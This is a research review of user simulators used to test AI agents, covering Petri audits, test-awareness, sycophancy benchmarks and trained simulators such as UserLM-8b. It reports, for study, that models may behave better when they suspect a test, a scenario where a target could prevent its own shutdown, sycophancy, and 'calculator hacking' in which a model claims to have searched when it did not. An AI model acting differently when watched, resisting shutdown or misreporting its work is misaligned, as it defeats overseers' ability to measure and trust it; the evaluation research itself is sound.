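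An agent might refuse the first customer and give in to the second because the first customer's polished message looks like a test, so the agent follows the rules more carefully than usual. Or the agent may take both messages as genuine but refuse the first because a calm, courteous request puts little pressure on it. Real users may also wear an agent down over many messages, or mention something false in passing ("since its refundable just cancel it"). If a simulator states the same claim formally, the agent may be more likely to check it.

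### How an automated audit works

Petri is an open-source program for testing the behavior of language models. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026, Anthropic handed it to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

An audit starts from a seed, a short instruction that describes a situation to try. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri, comes with more than 170 seeds. In one, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one test is impossible to pass. A language model called the auditor turns the seed into a conversation with the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the user's messages, and usually also the target's standing instructions and tool results. A third model,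 the judge, then scores the transcript for faults such as sycophancy, deception and cooperation with misuse.

The auditor is therefore a user simulator that looks for misbehaviour instead of pursuing a customer's goal. It also invents the test environment, so the agent can recognise the test from an odd list of files as easily as from an odd user.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised the seeds and added a filter model that reads each of the auditor's actions before the target does and requests a rewrite if the action seems implausible. With both changes, Claude models said they were being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets, but several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities had become too inconspicuous for them to notice. A more realistic test can therefore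 improve a model's score without improving how the model behaves when it does notice an opportunity.

The filter can't remove every clue. Some come from implausible users or inconsistent tools, but others come from the scenario itself, such as when it gives a model unusual authority or access to secrets. Without those features, the audit would no longer test what its author intended.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a judge model an audit and a real conversation and asking which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one, so a rate of 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

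### When a model suspects a test

According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. If q is the share of an audit's conversations that the model takes for tests, r its rate of misbehaviour in those conversations and u its rate in the others, the audit measures

$$M = q\,r + (1-q)\,u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it believes are tests and 10% of the others. If it recognises 90% of an audit's conversations as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.8%. If a more realistic audit lowers that share to 70%, the measured rate is 4.4%. If the model mistakes 5% of its conversations with real users for tests, its rate with them is 9.6%. Even a large improvement in realism may therefore change the measured rate by only a point or two and leave most of the error in place.

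The error can go in either direction. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* notes that Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, while in some other models lower awareness is associated with less concerning behaviour.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the largest comparison of tests with real use. The team took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a model write the next reply, so every user message in these replays is genuine. They then compared the replays with the original conversations and with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 in all three. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript was a test, and other monitors read the model's reasoning.

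| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays of real use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME (mathematics problems) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

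Replays look almost exactly like real use on the first measure and roughly like it on the others. But the table doesn't show that simulated users' wording makes conventional tests recognisable. The detector relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, and a mathematics problem has no simulated user. The AIME row also shows that a model may recognise a test when asked but rarely think about oversight while working on it.

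Messages from real users can also make a model suspect a test. Some of the real conversations classified as tests came from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations, it judged those with harmful requests the least realistic. In a separate trial with harmful requests from WildChat, Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 1% of their replies. A simulated user who wrote exactly like a real one would probably still arouse some suspicion by asking for something dangerous.

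### Better messages or better surroundings?

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Petri's auditor, which usually wrote the user's messages itself, could instead get them from a model that had seen many real WildChat messages. Across 50 sycophancy audits, the realism win rate of the first message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. The win rate of whole audits didn't improve.

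The judge's reasoning suggests why better wording wasn't enough to disguise the audit. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%, but still often cited the harmful subject and the neatness of the story. Real people in a crisis seldom escalate step by step or systematically test the assistant's reasoning. The post doesn't report whether the target became more or less sycophantic, so it doesn't show how wording affects the target's behaviour.

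Kissane and colleagues changed the surroundings instead, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code for the audits with the impossible test. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This is weak evidence that recognizing an audit doesn't affect how often the model cheats, because a ten-point difference could easily have gone unnoticed with only 50 audits per condition, and the judge still picked out the audit two times in three.

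In another scenario, the target could prevent its own shutdown. With the original seed, the win rate was near zero even when the real materials were included. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. An ordinary user's phrasing could hardly make such a situation look routine.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tests two further changes. In the first, the target criticises a draft of each of the auditor's actions, and the auditor revises it. This made the audits more realistic, raising the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also became more sycophantic, while GPT-5.5 behaved slightly better. The revised audits were more detailed and gradual, and the researchers suspect that this made the Claude models more likely to give in to pressure.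 The second change, called Dish, runs the target inside real coding software such as Claude Code. It also made audits more realistic but left concerning behaviour roughly unchanged.

The two methods used different sets of scenarios, and the first revised invented tool results as well as the user's messages, so comparing them doesn't establish that the user's behaviour matters more than the software around the model. None of these experiments changes only a message's wording, while keeping its meaning and scenario fixed, and then measures the target's conduct.

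OpenAI's forecasts are indirect evidence that real wording alone doesn't make a test accurate. Williams and colleagues used replays to predict whether 20 kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared these predictions with ones based on the company's "Challenging Prompts", which also come from real users but had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the true rate changed by at least half, the predictions from replays had the right direction 12 times and those from the Challenging Prompts 7 times. The number of cases is small, but the result suggests that selecting only difficult messages can make a forecast less accurate even if people wrote them all.

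Users' wording also had little to do with the error in the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which arose mostly because the replay software differed from the real product. The forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. Without the differences between the software and the product, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

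### Who puts pressure on whom?

Even if a model never suspects a test, a simulated user may not put the same pressure on it as a real one would. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated users in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models, some of which they had fine-tuned on people's ratings of earlier replies. GPT-4o then played each participant, based on that person's background, values and wishes for AI, and talked to the same four models. Another model scored both sides of each conversation for sycophancy from 1 to 10.

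The simulated users scored an average of 3.41 for sycophancy, compared with 1.18 for the people. The models' replies were also 0.41 points more sycophantic with simulated users. Fine-tuning had raised the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points, so replacing the people with simulated users changed the measurement almost as much as fine-tuning did.

With people, a user message that was one point more sycophantic predicted a rise of 0.151 points in the sycophancy of the model's next reply, whereas with simulated users it predicted a fall of 0.084 points. A researcher who relied on simulated users to study how flattery builds up over a conversation would therefore have got the direction of this effect wrong. Wording may not be the cause, though, since the simulated users also chose different topics. They tended towards familiar debates such as remote work and avoided sensitive ones such as abortion.

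An overly agreeable simulated user can also hide misbehaviour that a real user would object to. OpenAI found that real conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. The violations may have caused the change in mood, but a simulated user who thanks the model for every answer would not show that sign of a problem.

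Simulated users who push back may not do so when real users would. GPT-6 Luna, one of the simulators that Huang tested, objected to 21.1% of the assistant's correct challenges and 48.8% of its mistaken ones. Real users objected to 19.3% and 23.8%. If half of an assistant's challenges are correct, 70% of Luna's objections are to mistaken ones, compared with 55% of real users'. A benchmark that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would then often penalise a model for accepting a valid correction.

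Luna also responded to 21.2% of challenges by saying the assistant had misread the request, compared with 5.7% for real users. In a sample of 40 such replies, about half reinterpreted the request, while the rest insisted on the original request in other words. A user who writes "I meant something else" lets the assistant change its answer without giving in, which makes the test easier.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) deals with part of this problem by planning the pressure in advance. Each of its 500 scenarios has a user profile, a texting style and a plan for five messages. In one, a user who is anxious about a performance review presses the model to justify manipulating the results of an experiment. The simulator follows the plan but adapts each message to the model's last reply. A model fails if it changes a well-supported position because the user insists or is upset,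 or if it ignores new evidence. A separate score covers whether the model acknowledges the user's feelings, so it can show sympathy without losing points for sycophancy.

Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model check that the simulated users sounded human. They also wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one on which a DeepSeek model failed. This selection makes the benchmark deliberately hard, so its failure rates don't measure how often a model gives in to ordinary users.

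### Simulated users in distress

Clinicians have checked some of the simulated users in mental-health tests. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to create 30 kinds of user by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six intentions, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each kind of user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots gave concerning replies most often to users with symptoms of psychosis or mania, and gave them more often as the conversations went on.

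Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of the exchanges, judging that 44% read as genuine, 36% were broadly plausible, and only 1% were clearly artificial. This is good evidence that individual exchanges are believable, but not that the simulated users vary as much as real patients do. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people's conversations about emotional wellbeing were more varied than those on any other subject, while the simulated ones closely resembled one another. Weilnhammer and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't calibrate their simulated users to real patients.

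Other checks are smaller. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), four clinicians read ten conversations and judged which of two simulators sounded more like a teenager. They knew that all the conversations were simulated, so their ratings could show which simulator was more realistic but not whether either would pass for a real teenager. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports an early trial of another mental-health test, in which clinicians found the simulated users highly realistic. But the automated judge rated the chatbots' safety more leniently than the clinicians did, so realistic simulated users don't guarantee an accurate safety score.

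Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether a single user message could change a chatbot's behaviour. They found the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation and had the chatbot answer the preceding message again, once as written and once after a model had rewritten it to calm the situation. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. Both replies were newly generated, so the difference didn't arise just because the original reply was unusually bad. The rewrite changed the message's content as well as its wording, but researchers could use the same method to isolate wording by rewriting a real message in a simulator's style, keeping its meaning, and comparing the model's replies to the two versions.

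### Why not use only real conversations?

Some tests would be unethical with real people, such as putting a person in a manic episode in front of an untested chatbot to see whether it encourages her. Replays avoid this danger because the user never receives the new reply, but for the same reason they can't show how she would have responded to it. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. It may help more with harms that build up gradually.

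Privacy also limits what researchers can replay. The OpenAI team used only conversations from people who allowed the company to use their data, removed identifying information, and left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People who discuss the most sensitive matters may well be among those who opt out. Researchers outside the company can't see these conversations. They can replay public ones from WildChat, but the resulting forecasts are off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT data.

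Rare failures are the hardest to find by sampling conversations at random. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. With simulated users, researchers can create the relevant situation hundreds of times, and the users don't always have to be lifelike to expose failures. In the study that introduced Dish, giving the ordinary auditor more attempts uncovered more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 than using a similar amount of computing power to improve realism, although the resulting audits were easier to recognise as tests.

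## Can simulated users be made to write like real ones?

Developers can already make simulated users write much more like people, but the most lifelike ones tend to leave out parts of the task. Developers can prompt the model to drop a habit they have noticed, such as constant thanks. They can also give it profiles of real users, which add habits that no developer would think to list. Finally, they can train the model, which otherwise keeps slipping back into writing like a helpful assistant.

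### Asking for different behaviour

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to be less cooperative and to express doubt. The table shows that, on the same 50 τ-bench tasks, this made some of the model's habits more like people's and others less so.

| Feature (% of user turns) | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
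| Requests for clarification | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Hedging | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Dashes | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |
| Emotional words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes of plan | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Before the simulator was asked to express doubt, it hedged about as often as people do. The request nearly doubled that rate. When asked to express frustration, however, the simulator used emotional words less often.

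Zhou and colleagues summarise such comparisons with the User-Sim Index, a simple average of six scores, each out of 100, though the equal weighting is open to dispute. Four scores cover behaviour. The fifth covers how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and the sixth covers how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings. With the new prompt, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

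More than half of the fall in the index came from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. That drop looks worse than it is, because a change of less than one percentage point in the share of turns with emotional words was enough to lower the Dice score for emotion from 100 to 70. The rise in the calibration error, from 0.18 to 0.29, is more worrying. Still, these results come from one prompt for one model, and Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that prompting can't work.

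A narrow instruction can bring a simulator closer to real users on a feature that is easy to count. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users wrote an average of 4.3 messages per conversation, while a model given a description of the scenario wrote 8.6. Adding a limit on length reduced this to 4.5. The simulator with the limit still lacked very long messages, though. Its longest message in a conversation averaged 160 words, compared with 252 for real users.

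Prompting does much less to make the messages seem human overall. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o to spread its request over several turns, keep it short and make the occasional typo. They tried several prompts and kept the one that best predicted real users' messages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave GPT-4o's opening messages an average 3% chance of being human, compared with 90% for real ones. Google Research's *ConvApparel* also describes faults that go beyond wording, such as unusual patience and encyclopedic knowledge.

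### When the simulator overacts

Some of τ-bench's goals include how the customer feels. Given the instruction "You are extremely distraught", GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now," while Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls this exaggeration of an instructed trait "directive amplification". A single adjective doesn't specify how strongly to express the trait, and some models express it in an extreme form.

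To measure the effect of such instructions, Zhu and colleagues had a language model remove them from the τ-bench goals and leave only the task. The average message from GPT-5-mini shrank from 1,218 characters to 514, and its rate of frustrated words fell from 16.7% to 2.1%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 1.2% to 0.9%. Given the same goal, one simulator can exaggerate a customer's frustration while another stays calm, which makes scores obtained with different simulators hard to compare.

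Without these instructions, the agent (GPT-4.1) did better on the shop tasks with all six simulators, and its average success rate rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Its average on the airline tasks hardly changed. Overacting can't explain all of the rise, because one of the largest gains, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, which hardly overacts. The instructions may also have affected what the customers did, for example by telling them to insist on a refund.

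### Borrowing the habits of real users

Zhu and colleagues used real conversations instead of adjectives to describe how users write. They had GPT-4o read the WildChat conversations of 7,275 people and write a profile of each, with up to 15 commands and examples from the person's own messages. One command is to repeat words for emphasis, and its example, "the most the most famous food", shows how far to take the habit. Where possible, the profile also includes details such as age and education, although the model's guesses at missing details were right only 64% of the time.

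The profile visibly changes the simulator's wording. For example, one student had asked for help with "Class 6th ncert civics questions". Given only the student's goal, the simulator began "Hi there!" and continued in formal prose, but when given the profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things the government does".

In a larger test, GPT-4o replayed 600 real conversations as the user, once given only the goal and once given the profile as well. It also played the assistant and judged whether the real and simulated users matched in five respects.

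| What the judge compared | Match with goal only (%) | Match with profile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2 | 39.0 |
| Language and style | 6.2 | 26.2 |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| How information is shared | 7.7 | 36.0 |
| Pacing | 6.5 | 32.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 45.3 |

Technical knowledge almost always matched, with or without a profile, which raises both averages. Across the other four rows, adding a profile raised the match rate from about 7% to 33%, but two thirds of the comparisons still failed. Language and style remained the hardest to match.

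The result is also probably too optimistic for new conversations. To prevent leaks, Zhu and colleagues deleted examples from the conversation under test, but they kept the commands. In 530 of the 600 cases, GPT-4o had used that conversation, alone or with others, to write the commands. Following a command to avoid capital letters, written because the user avoided them in that conversation, is easier than predicting how she will write in a new one.

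A profile can also record a passing mood as a lasting trait. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues warn that if a user was annoyed because her original agent kept failing, the profile may describe her as critical. The simulated user then stays critical even of an agent that has met every requirement.

On τ-bench, adding random WildChat profiles to the bare goals lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shop tasks. On shop tasks, the change ranged from a gain of 5.7 points with GPT-5-mini as the customer to a loss of 15.5 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Zhu and colleagues say that gpt-oss-20b ignored the profiles, so its loss is hard to attribute to lifelike wording. Without this model, the average loss would be 5.3 points on airline tasks and 1.1 on shop tasks.

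*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) builds on the same idea. Its software compresses a person's conversations into a list of numbers, then turns those numbers into commands. By choosing new numbers, a tester can create simulated customers who resemble the real ones without copying any of them.

### Reversing the roles

Profiles don't change the underlying model, which has learned to write as an assistant. Naous and colleagues instead trained models on 343,951 WildChat conversations with the roles reversed, so that they learned to produce the user's next message rather than the assistant's reply.

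A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples. The model writes the opening message from a summary of the user's goal, then the second and third messages in response to the assistant's replies, and finally a marker that ends the conversation. The summaries, written by GPT-4o, deliberately leave out details because in early trials a model given every detail repeated them. A model given no summary couldn't be steered towards a task.

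The larger of the two resulting models is UserLM-8b. One way to measure what it learned is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts real text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens of real users' messages, and P is the probability that the model gave each one. A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. On messages from people whose conversations weren't in the training data, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 4.3, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant of the same size, had a perplexity of 21.4.

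UserLM-8b's opening messages were as varied as those of real users, and Pangram gave them an average 80% chance of being human. The model was also far better than GPT-4o at ending a conversation where the real user had ended it.

### Why a better assistant need not be a better user

Assistants are trained to give complete, orderly and accommodating answers, whereas a real user can be brief, leave things out, insist on what she came for and walk away. In one test by Naous and colleagues, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o left the user role and tried to answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. In another test, the assistant suggests a different topic. GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time and UserLM-8b 95%.

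The smaller GPT-4o-mini beat GPT-4o on both tests. Naous and colleagues also found that they got better user models by starting from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, than from one already trained as an assistant. Their conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators rests on a few pairs of models, which is too little evidence for a general rule. Among the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, the more capable GPT models tended to resemble people more closely, but in other model families capability did not reliably predict resemblance.

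Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt 65 mathematics and programming tasks ten times with each of several simulated users. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance.

### Lifelike in chat, confused in customer service

UserLM-8b did badly on τ-bench. Its User-Sim Index was 62.0, while the best simulator scored 76.0 and one group of people scored 92.7 when measured against another. Only two models beat its score of 80.0 for reactions to errors, but it scored just 30.8 for communication style and 50.8 for how it gave information. It also sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

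The two sets of results are compatible because the tests measured different things. The Pangram test covered only the opening message. The role test checked whether the simulator would answer its own question, so a simulator could pass it and still greet a customer. UserLM-8b was also trained with short summaries, whereas a τ-bench goal can include names, order numbers, fallback options and conditions for accepting them.

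An experiment by Gul and colleagues shows how much the length of the goal matters. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it met four conditions:

- it had no basic faults, such as copying the goal or switching roles
- it ended properly
- it conveyed at least 80% of the sub-goals
- it fooled at least one of three detectors of simulated text

Half of UserLM-8b's conversations were valid when it had one sub-goal, 10% were valid when it had three, and none were valid when it had seven. The share of sub-goals it conveyed also fell, from 88% to 47%. A simulator can therefore pass as human in a casual chat but fail at a task such as returning the right item from an order.

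### Learning what the user thinks

A model trained to imitate users' wording can also match their tone but express the wrong opinion. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, found that models trained to copy people's comments often took the opposite position from the real person. A user who disagrees may write "bad idea" one day and, sarcastically, "well, what a promising start" the next, so her exact words don't reliably show what she thinks.

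HumanLM therefore learns to describe six aspects of the user's state before it writes: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and manner of communication. A language model scores how well each description fits the real reply, and reinforcement learning trains HumanLM to produce descriptions that score higher. On data from about 26,000 people, its replies scored on average 16.3% higher for agreement with the real ones than those of the best alternatives. In a live test, 111 people replied to a Reddit post and compared three simulated replies with their own. HumanLM's reply came closest for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models.

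Most of the data consists of comments, reviews and emails. The gain was smallest on chats with AI assistants, which are closest to the conversations in agent tests, rising from 5.83 to 6.08 on a 100-point scale. So it isn't surprising that HumanLM did badly as a τ-bench customer, with a User-Sim Index of 46.9, the lowest of the 31 simulators. The version tested was trained on Reddit users' opinions about other people's personal problems. Wu and Khatua say in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that they spent about a month on synthetic training data before deciding to collect data from real users.

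### Rewarding natural wording and a complete goal

Reinforcement learning can also reward a simulator for passing as human, but the result depends on who judges. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether a reply could have come from a particular person, given that person's earlier messages. Both people and language models judged the trained simulators better than the alternatives in chats and Reddit discussions.

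Gul and colleagues got the opposite result with language models as judges. Simulators trained this way produced fewer valid conversations (7.0% and 10.5%, with two versions of the judge) than one trained with no reward for naturalness (20.7%). The studies measured success differently, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues' judge could refer to the person's earlier messages, which may have made its task easier.

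For their own simulator, UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues used a small classifier that learns to tell real users from simulated ones. A classifier trained only once was easy to exploit. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had discovered that it could fool the classifier by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. They therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The reward for a conversation is

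$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

The first factor is 0 if the conversation has a basic fault and 1 otherwise. The three terms in brackets reward conveying the goal, fooling the classifier and ending at the right time.

| Who wrote the user's messages | Sub-goals conveyed (%) | Fooled a detector (%) | Valid conversations (%) |
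|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a prompt | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 is clearly the best of these simulators at combining the two aims, but the "fooled a detector" test is lenient, since fooling one of three is enough. The strictest detector, trained to recognise UserLM-2.0, gave the simulator's conversations an average 9% chance of being real, compared with 96% for genuine ones. Before reinforcement learning, the simulator scored 25% against a detector trained on it. The training that taught it to convey the goal also left it with habits that a specialised detector can learn.

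It is also untested in the role of a customer. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on chats without tools, always with the same small assistant.

Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, MIMESIS, on a wider range of behaviour. Some of its data comes from people who reported why they had sent each message and how they felt about the reply. From these reports, the researchers identified 13 behaviours that make users difficult, such as judging the answer by unstated criteria, adding demands one by one and refusing to clarify. They then trained MIMESIS to produce these behaviours in customer service scenarios, giving it a higher reward when the behaviours were well timed and fitted the facts of the case.

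MIMESIS beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on four tests of user simulation, including a τ-bench test based on the User-Sim Index. On the RealUserSim test, it scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. Both figures are far above the 45.3% that Zhu and colleagues reported for GPT-4o with profiles. The two papers probably applied the test differently, so their scores shouldn't be compared.

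### Does a lower score mean a more realistic user?

Phan and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with many different simulators. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when the three leading commercial models played the customer. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% that Phan and colleagues report for people. They take this as evidence that trained simulators better reproduce the difficulty of real users.

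The figure for people is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 as the agent. If Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the 20-point gap may come from the newer agent being better at the tasks, and the trained simulators may be closer to a figure that no longer applies.

Even with the right human figure, a match wouldn't prove that the simulator behaves like people. Suppose the simulator makes mistakes in 30% of conversations, such as giving the wrong order number. The agent succeeds in 20% of those conversations and 82% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 63%. This is almost exactly the human figure, even though the conversations without mistakes are far too easy and the others are useless.

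When an agent fails with a simulated user, the reason for the failure can show whether the simulator was being realistic or malfunctioning. Zhu and colleagues examined tasks in which the agent succeeded with the plain simulator but failed once they added a profile. In one, a customer who wrote in capitals typed "GIMME A REFUND PLS" and the agent took this as a request to cancel. A real customer might well write that, so the failure is evidence about the agent. In another, the goal told the customer to insist on a refund five times and never cancel, but a hesitant profile made her agree to cancel at the first suggestion. The agent was marked as failing that task even though the simulator had abandoned its goal.

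A third case is harder to judge. A terse simulated customer, whose goal was to cancel two reservations, wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed," and the agent cancelled four. People do write like this, and a careful agent would have checked. But a real customer knows which trips she still wants to take, and would probably have named them or objected.

The fall from 74.6% to 57.4% in the UserLM-8b experiment has the same ambiguity. UserLM-8b conveyed about 76% of the information in the goals, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, so the assistant more often lacked information it needed. UserLM-8b also made demands that weren't in the goal, such as forbidding two built-in Python functions or choosing a name for the program. Real programmers make such demands too, but if the scoring program looks for the original name, an assistant that uses the name the user chose will fail.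 Some of the 17 points surely reflect the difficulty of working with a less tidy user, but we can't tell how many without results from people doing the same 65 tasks.

### Natural wording and control of the task

Simulating users realistically conflicts with scoring agents against a fixed answer. A fixed answer requires a fixed goal, but real users forget things, change their minds and add requests. A simulator that copies all of this will sometimes make the stored answer wrong, while one that never departs from the goal leaves the agent's handling of such changes untested.

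A developer can ease the conflict by separating what the user does from how she says it. A program can track which facts the user has revealed, as in the tests by Shim and colleagues, or decide when she may reveal them, as in disclosure gating. The lifelike model then handles only the wording. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) gives the simulator an action for each message, such as changing the request, correcting the assistant's mistake or supplying information. The judge then checks that the message carries out the action and sounds like a person. As another compromise, one of the simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) takes the opening message from a real conversation and has a prompted model write the rest. This limits the tester to requests that real users have made.

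Researchers can also let a lifelike simulator run freely and discard the conversations that go wrong. With UserLM-2.0 this costs an estimated $0.11 per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But conversations with simple goals are kept far more often. In tests by Gul and colleagues, 91% of the conversations with one sub-goal were valid, compared with only 13% of those with seven. If a benchmark began with equal numbers of goals of each size from one to seven sub-goals, the simplest would make up 28% of the remaining conversations and the most complex 4%. An agent would then seem better at complicated requests than it is, because few of them were left.

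Repeating each goal until it yields a valid conversation would restore the balance, but each of the most complex goals would take about eight attempts. Even then, the filter's criteria would not fit all real users, since it would reject one in five of the real conversations.

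## How can a user simulator be validated?

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose. Suppose a simulated customer wants to return a faulty kettle and has instructions to give the order number only when the agent asks for it. Researchers might check four things:

- Does she sound human? "hi my kettles broke, order 4471" does.
- Does she follow her goal and instructions? The same message fails this check, because the agent hadn't asked for the number.
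- Do simulated customers as a group behave like real ones? They don't if all of them open with the order number and only a third of real customers do.
- Does a test with simulated customers rank agents in the same order as a test with real ones?

A simulator can pass any one of these checks and fail the others, and many validation studies cover only one or two.

### Good ratings from annotators

*COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 281 travel-planning tasks, with GPT-5 as the traveller. The agent had to find a trip that met every requirement and was among the best available by some measure, such as price. To check the simulator, an outside annotation service rated 198 of its replies, taken from 45 conversations, on a scale of 1 to 5. The replies averaged 3.9 for clarity and 3.7 for how well they suited the conversation. Annotators found invented facts in 6.1% of replies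 and mistakes in revealing requirements in 4.0%. Qin and colleagues conclude that the simulator is a realistic tool for testing agents.

The ratings show that most replies made sense, but not that travellers write like this, because the reported results include no ratings of real travellers' messages. Unrealistic messages may even score higher for clarity, since the top grade is for "crystal clear communication of requirements and goals". The Lisbon opening, "hi need a hotel in lisbon, 2 of us, mid may", would probably get a middling grade. If real travellers averaged 3.0 for clarity, a simulator with 3.9 would be too clear, and raising its score to 4.5 would make it less realistic.

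Ratings of single replies also can't show whether the mix of users is right. COMPASS has 108 kinds of traveller, who differ in how quickly they reveal requirements, how they write, how carefully they check suggestions and how far they trust the agent. Agents did worse the more turns a traveller took to reveal all their requirements, although some of those travellers may have had more requirements to reveal. An agent's score therefore depends partly on how many travellers the designers included who take many turns to do this.

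Repeating the test wouldn't expose a mistake in this mix, because every run drew on the same kinds of traveller. The results were consistent over five runs, with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point in the share of tasks in which Claude 4 Sonnet found one of the best trips.

### Did the simulator follow its instructions?

*UserProxyBench*, by Jain and Sandhu, checks simulators against their own instructions on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turns the goal and the simulator's standing rules into four to eight pass-or-fail criteria, and it must quote the instruction behind each one. GPT-5.6 Sol reviews the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then applies them to the conversations. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulator meets every criterion:

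$$\mathrm{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} c_{ij}$$

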